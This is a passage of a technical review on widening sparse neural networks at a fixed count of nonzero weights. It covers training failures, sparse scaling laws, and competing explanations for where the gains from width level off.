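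The optimizer AdaFactor scales the learning rate of each matrix by the root mean square of its weights, which zeros lower. At a density of 1/256, the learning rate would be 16 times too low. Frantar and colleagues avoid this by computing the root mean square over the unpruned weights only.

### How training fails

Gao and colleagues report that their procedure produces many dead neurons. If an MLP neuron loses its bias and all its incoming weights, it outputs zero for every input. Its outgoing weights then have no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them until the top-k step removes them too. Once the weights on both sides are zero, every gradient for that neuron is zero and training can't revive it. RigL would never select its connections. SET could reactivate them, but they would start at zero and stay there. Reviving the neuron requires giving its weights new nonzero values, and Gao and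 colleagues name better reinitialization as a promising improvement.

The floor of four nonzero weights per neuron makes dead neurons less likely, but it raises the loss. It may also preserve neurons that the model has no use for, which would make a random sample of neurons look less interpretable. In the widest model, MLP neurons have eight incoming weights on average, but even a purely random mask would leave about 4% of them with fewer than four, so the floor affects more neurons than one might expect from the average. It is worth training at least one model per width without the floor to measure how much it raises the loss.

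**Instability.** Sparse models need high learning rates, which also make them easier to destabilize. Gao and colleagues found gradient clipping essential. They also found that warming up the learning rate over the first 1% of training was critical at higher rates and substantially improved the best loss they could reach. A longer warmup helped slightly more. Without these safeguards, a run may diverge. Instability may also be keeping the model from a better learning rate if the best rate in a sweep is just below the one at which training collapses. In dynamic sparse training, the loss jumps at each mask update, which gives the loss curve a sawtooth shape. Smaller, more frequent updates reduce the jumps.

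Pruning over too short a period can lower accuracy. Frantar and colleagues pruned an image classifier to 93.75% sparsity on several schedules. Accuracy was 45.28% when they pruned from 25% to 75% of the way through training, 45.33% when they lengthened the period to 12.5–87.5%, and 44.65% when they shortened it to 47.5–62.5%. Moving a period of normal length earlier or later, or changing how often they updated the mask, made a difference of at most 0.24 points.

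The shape of the schedule could matter more at very low density. On the linear schedule, the widest model on the ladder goes from 5K to K nonzero weights in the last 1.6% of the annealing period. On the cubic schedule, the same reduction takes the last 25% of the pruning period. This may be why Gao and colleagues needed longer annealing for their sparsest models. But they reached a similar final loss with schedules that thinned the model very rapidly in the first few steps. A bug that made their embeddings and biases sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training also seems to have done no harm, since fixing it made the models very slightly worse. Their method can still change the mask after annealing ends, so a rushed schedule probably does less harm than in gradual pruning, where removed weights don't return.

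### Telling poor training from too much sparsity

If the held-out loss stops improving or gets worse at d = 1,024, the training loss helps identify the cause. If the training loss is lower than the narrower model's and only the held-out loss is higher, the wide model is overfitting. If the training loss is higher too, training failed to find a solution that exists, because by the containment argument, the wide model could have copied the narrow one with a free choice of mask.

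Two common design choices weaken that argument. A floor rules out the copy, because the copy leaves the additional neurons empty. If the embeddings count towards K, equal density also rules out the copy, because it moves weights from the embeddings to the layers. In the example plan, the embeddings hold 25% of the budget at d = 128 but 4% at d = 1,024. A small deficit could come from either rule, and training the model again without the floor, or with the embeddings at their original budget, would show which rule caused it. The argument does not apply to a fixed random mask, which may also be too sparse to work well.

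Next, each width needs its own learning-rate sweep, and the best rate should fall well inside the range tested. Frantar and colleagues sometimes saw slightly worse results at 64-fold compression, and they suspected the cause was imperfect pruning and optimization rather than sparsity itself.

Neuron survival shows whether the model is as wide as its dimensions suggest. The simplest measure is the share of neurons with at least one incoming and one outgoing nonzero weight. A stricter test is to replace each neuron's output with its average and check whether the model's predictions change. If 60% of the MLP neurons die at d = 2,048, the model has fewer working neurons than a model with d = 1,024 in which all survive.

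Recording how many mask positions change between checkpoints also helps. According to *Sparse-BitNet*, a healthy run has many changes early on and gradually fewer as the mask settles. If the mask hardly changes from the start, it probably froze before the search got going. If it is still changing rapidly at the end, the run may need more steps or a lower final learning rate.

The most direct test is to start the wide model from a trained narrow one. The new neurons get random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so the output stays the same but they can still learn. Training then continues while the number of nonzero weights falls back to K. If this model beats one of the same width trained from scratch on the same total number of tokens, the problem was the ordinary training procedure. The neurons probably have too few connections each if the model does no better, most neurons are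 alive, the best learning rate is inside the range tested, and longer annealing makes no difference.

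## Testing whether capability improves, and why it might

Widening an image classifier while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed usually makes it more accurate, up to a certain width. The gain ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points and is largest in networks that started with very few neurons. There are three main explanations, but none covers all the results.

### Image classifiers with fixed random masks

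Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Golubeva and colleagues. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The baseline has 64 channels in its first layer and 11.7 million weights. They widened it up to fourfold, using a fixed random mask to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and also trained dense networks of the same widths.

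| Width | Widening factor f | Dense: weights | Dense: accuracy | Sparse, 11.7 million weights: accuracy | Share of the gain due to width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 11.7 million | 68.03% | – | – |
| 90 | 1.4 | 22.8 million | 69.11% | 69.56% | 1.42 |
| 128 | 2 | 45.7 million | 70.22% | 70.02% | 0.91 |
| 181 | 2.8 | 90.7 million | 70.91% | 70.66% | 0.91 |
| 256 | 4 | 180.6 million | 71.89% | 70.53% | 0.65 |

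Up to a width of 181, the sparse networks did about as well as dense ones with up to eight times as many weights. At 256, the dense network continued to improve but the sparse one did not. Its training accuracy began to fall at about the same width, which suggests that the problem was difficulty in training rather than overfitting.

Based on interpolation between the dense results, a dense network would need about 71 million weights to match the best sparse one. That is a dense-equivalent multiplier of about six, if the dense network grows only in width.

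On three datasets of smaller images, accuracy also rose with width and then fell. The gains were largest on the harder tasks and in the smaller networks. Networks that already classified every training image correctly still gained some test accuracy.

The handwritten-digit network with 3,970 weights improved more. Its accuracy rose from about 90% with five hidden neurons to a peak of 96.3% with 80 and again with 160, so widening removed more than half of the errors.

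Golubeva and colleagues repeated this test without the nonlinear function. A linear network multiplies its input by a single matrix however many hidden neurons it has, so extra neurons can't make its boundaries between classes more complicated. Accuracy still rose, from about 90% to 92.7% at a width of 40. They conclude that the added capacity of a wider nonlinear network cannot fully explain the improvement.

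The conclusion holds for nonlinear capacity, but the control is flawed because going from five hidden neurons to nine also makes the linear network more expressive. A linear classifier with ten classes generally needs nine independent directions to set its ten scores freely, and five hidden neurons provide at most five. A cleaner control would start from ten or more hidden neurons.

### Masks that change during training

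*Sparse-IFT* (Thangarasa, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tests Sparse Wide, a method that widens every layer and changes which weights are nonzero during training. The method holds the number of arithmetic operations constant. This also fixes K, the number of nonzero weights, if all layers are fully connected and equally dense. In a convolutional network, K is only approximately constant, because some layers use each weight more often than others.

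The experiment widened ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The dense network reached 77.0% accuracy. Each figure below is an average over three seeds.

| Mask | f = 1.4 | f = 2 | f = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, random | 78.5% | 78.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed, chosen before training (SNIP) | 77.8% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Changing, random regrowth (SET) | 78.8% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
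| Changing, regrowth by gradient (RigL) | 79.1% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

Accuracy kept rising with width when the mask changed during training, as it does in RigL, but with a random mask nearly all the benefit came from the first increase in width. RigL's lead over the random mask grew from 0.6 to 1.9 points. SNIP, which scores the weights once at the start and removes the least important, did worse than the random mask. Thangarasa and colleagues attribute this to SNIP pruning the largest layers too heavily.

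On ImageNet, Sparse Wide raised ResNet-18 from 70.9% to 74.4% at f = 3.2, using the dense network's training settings. (These baselines are higher than those of Golubeva and colleagues, who shrank the images to save storage and estimate that this lowered accuracy by 1–2 points.) The dense ResNet-34, which is deeper and has about twice as many weights, reached 74.2%, so the multiplier is closer to two than to six when the comparison is with a deeper dense network. Widening is evidently an inefficient way to add weights to a dense network, so comparing sparse networks only with wider dense ones overstates their advantage.

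The method also improved ResNet-34 itself, from 74.2% to 76.8%, and BotNet-50, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, from 77.5% to 78.6%.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Thangarasa and colleagues trained GPT-3 Small, a model with 125 million parameters, on 2.5 billion tokens, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.8% to 34.7% when they doubled the width. But a model this small barely beats guessing on some of these benchmarks. Its score went from 24.6% to 25.6% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%, and from 49.4% to 50.4% on Winogrande, where guessing gets about 50%. Held-out loss would be a more sensitive measure.

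An older experiment shows a gain of the same general shape but a different size. In *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences*, Keller and Van keirsbilck (2021) build masks by tracing paths through a network, with each path linking one channel per layer. Low discrepancy sequences are deterministic and spread points more evenly than random numbers do, but for the test of width they drew the paths at random. The network had five convolutional layers and about 70,400 weights, and it classified CIFAR-10 images into ten classes.

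| Widening factor f | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0% | 36% | 55% | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 82.90% | 83.59% | 80.48% | 83.20% | 82.03% | 77.34% |

The best result is only 0.7 points above the baseline, which is too little to count as a gain. In a related test with sparser networks, Keller and Van keirsbilck changed only the pattern of connections, and accuracy varied between 77.7% and 81.6%. The drop at f = 8 is larger than that variation, so it is probably real.

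Some other results do not test the claim, although they appear to support it. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026), small sparse networks approach perfect accuracy once they have 128 to 256 hidden neurons, whichever rule selects the weights. But the sparsity stays at a fixed percentage, so the number of nonzero weights grows with the width. Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss of their activation-sparse language models scales as MLP width to the power −0.038, falling about 2.6% per doubling, but the added neurons also add weights.

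### Splitting the neurons of a trained network

To see the effect in a task whose features are known exactly, Kong and colleagues used a logical formula with 32 true-or-false inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses. The formula is true if all four inputs of at least one clause are true. It is true for half of the examples, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many of the false examples are near misses, in which a clause has only one false input.

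The dense network has 32 inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, so it has 8 × 32 + 8 = 264 weights. Splitting each hidden neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each. The copied outgoing weights bring the total to 272, so Kong and colleagues delete the eight smallest weights to return to 264.

The dense network, which trained for as long as the split ones, reached 78.7%. The split network reached 88.7% when Kong and colleagues divided the inputs at random, and 99.4% when they kept the four inputs of each clause together.

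A neuron that detects a clause has positive weights on that clause's four inputs, a negative bias large enough that the neuron activates only when all four inputs are on, and a positive outgoing weight. The dense network's weights clearly followed this pattern for four of the eight clauses, and the weights of the network with the clause-aware split did so for all eight.

The random split is the fairer test of what width alone can do, and it gained 10 points. The 99.4% result also depends on the mask, which gives the network part of the answer.

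For images, Kong and colleagues ran each picture through CLIP, a pretrained model that turns it into 512 numbers, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer on those numbers. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs. In the last column, each copy draws its inputs independently, so copies of the same neuron can share inputs and some inputs are left out.

| Hidden neurons before the split | Dense | Random split, no shared inputs | Random split, overlapping inputs |
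|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The accuracy gain shrinks from 18 points to 0.2 as the dense network grows. Kong and colleagues report that splitting a network's 32 neurons into 128 matched a dense network with 1.2 times the weights, and that other widths gave similar results. Interpolating between the dense accuracies in the table gives a weight multiplier of roughly 1.25 at 32 neurons and 1.6 at eight. Adding a few neurons to the dense network would therefore achieve the same 18-point gain.

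ImageNet shows the same trend. On 100 of its classes, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 60.3% with three hidden neurons and from 88.6% to 89.2% with sixteen. On all 1,000 classes, using a five-layer classifier, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 25.1% with eight neurons per layer and from 46.9% to 47.0% with sixteen.

Kong and colleagues conclude from the overlapping version that the gain comes from dividing the inputs cleanly, not from the added neurons alone. The table supports this only for the larger networks. With four neurons, the overlapping version did as well as the version with cleanly divided inputs, and with eight it achieved 7 of the 8 points of gain. With 32 or more neurons, it did worse than the dense network. A network that already works well may lose more from the dropped inputs than it gains from the width.

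They also used DropConnect to test whether random masking helps simply because it discourages overfitting. This established technique draws a new random mask at every training step and uses all the weights, scaled down, at test time. It did slightly worse than the dense network at every width, so reduced overfitting does not explain the gain.

### How far the results extend

The gain from widening depends on how many neurons a network has relative to the difficulty of its task, so a large network could still benefit if its task is hard enough. Kong and colleagues tested this by varying the number of CIFAR-100 classes along with the number of neurons. With all 100 classes, the gain from a random split fell from 5.9 points at 10 neurons to 0.9 at 25. When the number of classes grew with the network, from 40 at 10 neurons to 100 at 25, the gain stayed between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

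That is an extrapolation, because almost all of these experiments use small image or logic tasks, and Kong and colleagues did not test a transformer. When they trained a convolutional network together with a reasonably wide classifier, splitting the classifier's neurons made little difference (59.7% to 60.0% at 128 neurons). For transformers, the main evidence comes from scaling laws for sparse language models and Gao and colleagues' width sweep.

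### Greater expressive power

A wider network has more nonlinear neurons and more possible masks for the same K. A method that searches among the masks can take advantage of the additional ones. This explains why changing masks beat fixed ones in experiments by Thangarasa and colleagues, and why the gap grew with width.

But a fixed random mask involves no search, and it still added 2.6 points on ImageNet. The extra nonlinear neurons might account for that gain, but not for the gain in networks that fitted all their training images even before widening, because those networks could already represent the training data. Their improvement on new images depends on which solution training finds.

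The logic task shows this more clearly. Eight neurons, one for each clause, can solve it perfectly using 40 of the 264 weights, with the rest set to zero. The dense network could therefore have represented a perfect solution, but it scored 78.7% after training.

### Closeness to an infinitely wide network

Golubeva and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the network represents its inputs before training. Multiplying each hidden neuron's outputs for two images, then averaging over the neurons, measures how similarly the network represents the images. The function that gives this similarity for every pair is called a kernel. In a narrow network, the average covers only a few random neurons, so it is noisy. As the width goes to infinity, it approaches a fixed value. Wide dense networks tend to perform better, so they conjecture that a sparse network performs best when its kernel is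 closest to the infinite-width one.

For one hidden layer with m inputs, n neurons and density p, they estimate the mean squared distance between the two kernels as

distance ≈ (1/4m) · [ ¼ · (1/√p − 1)² + (m/n) · (1 − 1/π²) ].

The second term is the noise from having few neurons, and it shrinks as n grows. The first is the error from giving each neuron few inputs, and it grows as p falls. At a fixed budget, n·p is constant, so widening reduces the noise and increases the error. The total is smallest near

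p = √(np/4m).

The test used handwritten digits and networks with 6,352 weights, as many as a dense network with eight hidden neurons. Here n·p = 8 and m = 784, so the best density is about 5%, or about 160 neurons with 40 inputs each. According to the formula, the distance is about twelve times as large with the original eight neurons as with 160, and more than twice as large with 640. The trained networks were most accurate at about the width where the distance was smallest.

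The formula also does well on the other digit experiment. For 3,970 weights, it predicts a best width of about 125, and the best networks had 80 and 160 neurons.

The noise argument is the only one of the three explanations that predicts a particular best width, and it applies to random masks, where the choice of connections cannot help. It may also explain part of the gain in linear networks, although Golubeva and colleagues derived the formula only for nonlinear ones. Its main weakness is that it depends only on the number of neurons and the density, so it makes the same prediction for a random split and a clause-aware one, even though their accuracies differed by more than 10 points. It also describes a network before training, whereas Kong and colleagues split trained networks.

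### Fewer collisions between features

Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced interference. A neuron connected to all the inputs of two clauses can respond to both, and during training the clauses may push its weights in conflicting directions. They call this a collision. Fewer collisions should make a clean solution easier to find during training.

Suppose each clause has k inputs and the split makes the layer f times as wide, so that each neuron keeps a random 1/f of its inputs. The chance that a neuron keeps all 2k inputs of two particular clauses is about (1/f)^(2k). There are f times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of about

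f · f^(−2k) = f^(−(2k − 1)).

Kong and colleagues write α for f. In the logic task, the dense network has eight neurons and 28 pairs of clauses, which makes 8 × 28 = 224 collisions. With f = 2 and k = 4, the formula predicts a reduction by a factor of 2⁷ = 128, to 1.75. The formula assumes many inputs, and an exact count for 32 inputs gives about 0.55.

The split can also separate a clause's four inputs, and a neuron needs all four to detect the clause on its own. After a random split into halves, each of the 16 neurons has about a 5% chance of keeping all the inputs of a given clause. About 43% of the clauses, or three to four of the eight, are left without any neuron that receives all their inputs. This probably explains why the random split did so much worse than the clause-aware one, which leaves every clause intact. Kong and colleagues prove that every clause is likely to keep at least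 one such neuron if the network is large enough, but for 95% confidence in this example their bound requires 41 neurons before the split, and the network has eight.

Collisions could also explain why the dense network failed at a task it had enough neurons to solve. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a paper on the geometry of features, cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons mix several features by accident, even when there are enough neurons to represent them separately. A mask that separates the inputs prevents some of this accidental mixing.

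The measurements of interference are less conclusive than they look. One of them, feature capacity, is the share of its direction in weight space that a clause has to itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ holds the first-layer weights for clause i. A clause that overlaps with no other scores 1. For eight clauses, the total was 3.9 in dense networks, 7.0 after a clause-aware split and 6.8 after a random one, out of a possible 8. Splitting clearly reduced the overlap. But the two kinds of split scored almost the same, although the clause-aware one was consistently more accurate, so capacity misses something that matters for accuracy.

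The other main measure is the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of different neurons, which is 0 when two vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. It fell from 0.29 in the dense networks to 0.15 after a clause-aware split and 0.17 after a random one. Much of this fall is automatic, because splitting leaves neurons with fewer inputs in common. Keeping a random half of the weights in each of two vectors and setting the rest to zero halves their cosine similarity on average. Both measures correlate with accuracy as the width varies, but so would any other consequence of splitting.

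As a more direct test of the explanation, Kong and colleagues also traced which connections each clause uses and counted those that serve at least two clauses. The share of these connections was generally lower after a clause-aware split, though in some configurations the difference was small. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

The collision count does not explain why overlapping inputs did worse on CIFAR-100 either. The derivation allows neurons to draw their inputs independently, so it predicts the same reduction with or without overlap. It is also unclear what the features are in images. Kong and colleagues tried to group related inputs by analysing the dense network's weights, but this did no better than dividing them at random.

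The theory of superposition suggests why widening should eventually stop helping. *Spectral Superposition* summarizes a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes m outputs in superposition needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Widening at a fixed K relaxes only the limit on neurons, so more neurons cannot help once there are too few weights for the task. This fits the logic experiments, where the gain for networks with eight original neurons stopped growing at about 16 clauses. However, the proof leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give the width at which a given network will reach that point.

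## Finding where the gains level off

With K fixed, the first doubling of a transformer's width usually brings the largest gain. Later doublings bring less, and in some experiments the widest network does worse than a narrower one. Two groups have fitted formulas to this pattern. The formulas agree closely for modest widening but diverge for the very wide models that interest interpretability researchers.

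### Reading a curve of loss against width

A logarithmic axis suits width because gains tend to come with each doubling. The loss is harder to interpret because width can affect only part of it. Even a perfect model cannot predict text with certainty, and limited training data adds to the loss. If no change in model size could bring the loss below 2.70 nats, a seemingly small fall from 3.00 to 2.90 removes a third of the loss that changing the model's size could remove.

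The dense-equivalent multiplier avoids this problem. The experimenter trains dense models of several sizes, plots their loss against their number of weights, and finds the dense size that matches the sparse model's loss. Dividing that size by K gives the multiplier. The comparison works only if the sparse and dense models see the same data. Frantar and colleagues point to a result from the chip company Cerebras with a multiplier of about 5, but the sparse model was trained on more than five times as much data as the dense one.

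### A formula with a ceiling

Frantar and colleagues fitted their formula to 48 runs of T5, a language model that learns to fill in missing stretches of text, and 112 runs of vision transformers. The T5 runs combined four values of K (1.3 to 85 million), three training lengths (up to about 65 billion tokens) and four sparsities (0, 50%, 75% and 87.5%). The vision runs used the same sparsities with seven values of K and four training lengths. For D training tokens or images, the formula is

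loss = (a_S · (1 − S)^b_S + c_S) · K^(−b_N) + (a_D/D)^b_D + c.

The first term depends on the model's size, the second depends only on the amount of data, and c is the loss that no model can remove. Sparsity appears only in the first bracket, so the formula assumes that widening helps by the same factor at every K and with every amount of data.

To find the multiplier m, set the loss of a sparse model with K nonzero weights equal to the loss of a dense model with m·K weights. The data terms cancel, which leaves

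m = [(a_S + c_S) / (a_S · (1 − S)^b_S + c_S)]^(1/b_N).

For T5, a_S = 16.8, b_S = 0.722, c_S = 45.0 and b_N = 0.245. At 75% sparsity, the numerator is 16.8 + 45.0 = 61.8 and the denominator is 16.8 × 0.368 + 45.0 = 51.2, so the multiplier is (61.8/51.2)^4.08 = 2.16. The multiplier is 1.59 for models with twice as many total parameters as nonzero weights, 2.16 for four times as many and 2.63 for eight times as many. The values for the vision transformers are almost identical, at 1.60, 2.17 and 2.63.

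The exponent b_S determines how quickly the gains shrink. Doubling the width multiplies the density by 1/4, and 0.25^0.722 is 0.37, so each doubling reduces the loss by only 37% of the previous reduction. For a T5 model with 2.1 million nonzero weights, the formula predicts reductions of 0.30, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.015 nats for the first four doublings. If runs with different seeds vary by 0.02 nats, three seeds per width would probably be too few to detect the fourth reduction.

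As the width goes to infinity, (1 − S)^b_S goes to zero and the multiplier approaches (61.8/45.0)^4.08, or about 3.65. By this formula, a sparse T5 model can't match a dense one with more than about 3.65 times its nonzero weights, however wide the sparse model is.

This ceiling is an extrapolation, and a fragile one. Three constants describe the effect of only four sparsity levels, one of which is zero. A different formula,

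m = (1 + log₂(P/K))^0.7,

gives 1.62, 2.16 and 2.64 at the three sparse levels, which is almost the same, but it has no ceiling. Its exponent is simply a value that matches the published multipliers, and it has no theory behind it. It does show that the tested range barely constrains the limit.

Frantar and colleagues also tested their law on a model with 2.3 billion parameters, pruned to 75% sparsity. It had about 6.75 times as many nonzero weights as their largest earlier model, and its loss was close to the prediction. The test supports the law for larger numbers of nonzero weights, but it did not test sparsity outside the range already covered.

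### A formula with a turning point

Wu and colleagues trained 500 language models with the LLaMA-2 architecture on web text. K ranged from 15 million to 960 million, and sparsity went up to 93.75%, though they left out the highest sparsities for the largest models to save computation. They trained with SET, so the models were sparse from the first step.

For a single pass through the data, they multiply the size term of a dense scaling law by

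(1 − S)^ε + P · S^μ,

where P is a fitted constant and has nothing to do with the total parameter count. The fitted values are ε = −0.0097, P = −0.273 and μ = 0.847, and the size term is proportional to K^(−0.327). The second part is negative and lowers the loss as sparsity rises. The first part grows slowly as the density approaches zero, so the curve must eventually turn upward.

The multipliers are calculated as before. At 75% sparsity, the factor is 1.014 − 0.214 = 0.800, and 0.800^(−1/0.327) is about 2.0. The multipliers at 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% sparsity are about 1.6, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.2, so the last doubling of the total parameters adds almost nothing.

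The fitted loss reaches its minimum near S = 0.96, or about 4% density, just outside the tested range. The minimum is very shallow, with the multiplier at 2.24 both there and at 93.75% sparsity. The curve turns only because ε is slightly below zero. If ε were exactly zero and the other constants stayed the same, the multiplier would level off at 2.65.

This law's published constants, A = 5.24, B = 6.10 and E = 0.85, give realistic losses only if they are treated as natural logarithms. The coefficient of the size term is then e^5.24, or about 189. This does not affect the multipliers, because A cancels.

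Another inconsistency does matter, because it changes the multiplier. In the learning-rate table of Wu and colleagues, a model with 480 million nonzero weights at 75% sparsity has a perplexity of 17.19, slightly better than the 17.40 of a dense model with 1.92 billion weights. That would imply a multiplier above 4. But the text beside the table gives the best perplexity at that sparsity as 18.15, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2 and fits the law much better.

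Wu and colleagues also report a "loss-optimal" sparsity of 0.45–0.5. This differs from the minimum near 0.96 because they fix only the amount of unique text, then choose the number of nonzero weights (K), the number of passes through the text, and the sparsity together, with no limit on computation. Since K can grow, adding nonzero weights is an alternative to adding width. In their full law, repeated data stays useful longest at about 66% sparsity, while very large values of K help most at about 34%, and the best combination lies between the two. For an experiment with a fixed K and a single pass, the multipliers are the relevant result.

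### The average size during training

Both formulas use the number of nonzero weights at the end of training. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes using the average number over the whole run. Its models start dense and gradually lose weights. The paper replaces the model size in the Chinchilla law, a standard formula for the loss of dense language models, with this average.

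They argue that each training step lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the computation it uses, and so to the number of weights present at that step. The total reduction over all the steps therefore depends on the average number of weights. This argument leaves out the jump in loss each time weights are removed, but Jin and colleagues found that these jumps had little effect on the final loss.

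They fitted the law to 30 configurations at sparsities of 0–80%, and its predictions were off by 0.016 nats on average. They also trained pairs of sparse and dense models with the same average size on the same number of tokens, and each pair reached a similar loss. In a larger test, a model that shrank from 1.14 billion parameters to half that number scored 2.44, compared with 2.46 for a dense model that ended with 1.34 times as many. (The paper calls these scores perplexities, but they look more like losses.)

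At 80% sparsity, the average size was about twice the final size, so the multiplier is about 2. Frantar and colleagues' formula gives 2.3 at that sparsity and Wu and colleagues' gives 2.1, so the three sets of language-model experiments agree well there.

The average works less well beyond this range. On the pruning schedule of Frantar and colleagues, the average size divided by the final size is

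[0.25 + 0.5 · (1 − 0.75S)] / (1 − S) + 0.25.

The average predicts multipliers of 1.38, 2.13 and 3.63 at the three sparsities they tested, where their multipliers are 1.59, 2.16 and 2.63. The prediction is close at 75% sparsity but far too high at 87.5%. At a density of 1 in 1,000, it would be above 370, which is not credible.

By contrast, the prediction is too low for the models of Wu and colleagues. These models have K nonzero weights throughout training, so their average size is K and the predicted multiplier is 1, but their actual multiplier is about 2. A large average size may help, but a sparse model can gain from its width without ever having been dense.

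### Turning points on one scale

The table puts the experiments on a common density scale. Where performance was still improving at the lowest density tested, the density listed is only an upper limit on the turning point.

| Experiment | Mask | Result | Density | Widening factor f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubeva and colleagues, handwritten digits | Fixed, random | Best accuracy | 3–6% | 16–32 |
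| The same, linear network | Fixed, random | Best accuracy | 13% | 8 |
| Golubeva and colleagues, ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Fixed, random | Best accuracy | 13% | 2.8 |
| Keller and Van keirsbilck, small image network | Fixed, random | Clear decline | 2% | 8 |
| Thangarasa and colleagues, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Changing | Still improving | 10% | 3.2 |
| Jin and colleagues, language models | Gradual pruning | Still improving | 20% | 2.2 |
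| Frantar and colleagues, main runs | Gradual pruning | Still improving | 12.5% | 2.8 |
| Frantar and colleagues, sparser runs | Gradual pruning | Sometimes slightly worse | 1.6% | 8 |
| Wu and colleagues, language models | Changing | Fitted minimum loss, untested | 4% | 4.8 |
| Gao and colleagues, Python code | Largest weights at each step | Still improving | As low as about 0.1% | – |

Golubeva and colleagues put the best density for their convolutional networks generally at around 1–10%. Most of the turning points lie between 1% and 13%. Density alone doesn't show how architectures differ, though, and the best digit networks still had 25 to 50 connections per hidden neuron.

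How the mask is chosen appears to matter as much as the density. Fixed random masks have the earliest turning points. Gao and colleagues, whose masks can change at every step, report results down to far lower densities than any of the others.

### Poor optimization

When the mask can change during training, a wide model could represent the same function as a narrower one, so a loss that rises with width suggests a problem with training. Wu and colleagues used each batch only once, which also rules out overfitting to repeated text. The cause is less clear in the widest networks of Golubeva and colleagues, where training accuracy falls. Their fixed random mask may have excluded every good solution, in which case better training would not help.

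The pruning schedule can also create a false turning point. Jin and colleagues compared schedules with the same total computation and found that the best ones generally began pruning after 25% of the computation and finished at 75%. Keeping the network dense for the first 50% made the final loss worse, especially at high sparsity, and so did spreading the pruning over more than half of the run. Both changes leave the surviving weights less time to recover. An experimenter who tunes the schedule at 50% sparsity and reuses it at 95% might blame the extra width for a worse loss caused by too little recovery time.

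These percentages count only computation on nonzero weights, so a training step uses less computation when the model is sparser. For a model that ends at 80% sparsity, pruning from 25% to 75% of the way through the computation means pruning from roughly 10% to 50% of the way through the tokens.

### Too little data

Wu and colleagues attribute their turning point to a shortage of data. A very sparse model has many more weight positions than nonzero weights, and training on limited text cannot make full use of those positions. For example, a model with 120 million nonzero weights at 93.75% sparsity has 1.92 billion positions, so training on 1.3 billion tokens provides less than one token per position. Their smallest models kept improving up to the highest sparsity, which supports this explanation.

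Their formula does not capture this, because the sparsity factor contains neither K nor the number of tokens and so puts the minimum at the same density for every model. If data is the cause, the best density should fall as the amount of text grows.

Some of the T5 results also suggest that data matters. Frantar and colleagues report these perplexities after their shortest training length, about 16 billion tokens:

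| Nonzero weights | 50% sparse | 75% sparse | 87.5% sparse | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 17.11 | 15.64 | 14.73 | 67% |
| 42 million | 6.11 | 5.87 | 5.81 | 26% |

The last column gives the reduction in loss, in nats, from the second doubling of total parameters as a percentage of the reduction from the first. Under their scaling law, it should be 61% for both models. The smaller model comes close, but the larger model's gains shrink much faster. At 87.5% sparsity, the smaller model had about 1,600 training tokens per weight position, and the larger one had about 49. The faster decline is consistent with a shortage of data, but there were only six runs, and the larger model also has more neurons.

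More training could help because it brings new text or because it gives the search for a mask more time. Training the widest models once on twice as much text, without repetition, and once with two passes over the original text can separate these explanations. Time was the limit if both runs improve equally, and data was the limit if the new text helps much more.

### Too few connections per neuron

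A random split can leave a combination of inputs with no neuron connected to all of them. For C combinations of k inputs each and an accepted failure probability δ, the bound of Kong and colleagues on the number of neurons needed before the split is about

f^(k − 1) · ln(C/δ).

For the logic task and a 5% chance of failure, the required number of neurons is 41 when the split factor f is 2, 325 when f is 4, and about 2,600 when f is 8. Each doubling of f multiplies this requirement by eight but only doubles the number of neurons in the network, so a randomly widened network must eventually have too few.

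The bound is stricter than necessary because several neurons can jointly detect one combination. In the logic task, the random split improved accuracy with only eight original neurons.

With a learned mask, a low average number of connections per neuron need not be a problem, because training can give some neurons dozens of connections and leave others with none. Requiring a minimum number of connections per neuron limits how unevenly training can distribute them, so the turning point can come at a smaller width.

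The freedom to place connections does seem to matter. Frantar and colleagues also trained T5 models under a rule that allows only one nonzero weight in each group of four. This rule lowered the multiplier at a density of 1/4 from 2.16 to 1.62, which is barely higher than at a density of 1/2. With two nonzero weights in each group of eight, which permits more patterns at the same density, the multiplier was 1.81. These estimates come from fewer runs, but they suggest that part of the gain from width comes from having more masks to choose from.

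### Enough neurons already

If a network already has enough neurons for its task, adding more may not help. This can explain why the gains level off, but not why the loss would rise. It is the most likely reason that gains almost vanished in the larger image classifiers tested by Kong and colleagues. In their logic task, gains persisted when the number of clauses grew along with the number of neurons.

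Language models may be far from this point. The T5 law fits models with K from 1.3 to 85 million using a single multiplier, which would be surprising if the larger ones had begun to run out of uses for extra neurons. Language probably contains many more features than models of this size can represent separately. The results for 42 million nonzero weights are a reason for caution, because a surplus of neurons could also make the gains shrink faster.

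### Why the two laws disagree at high sparsity

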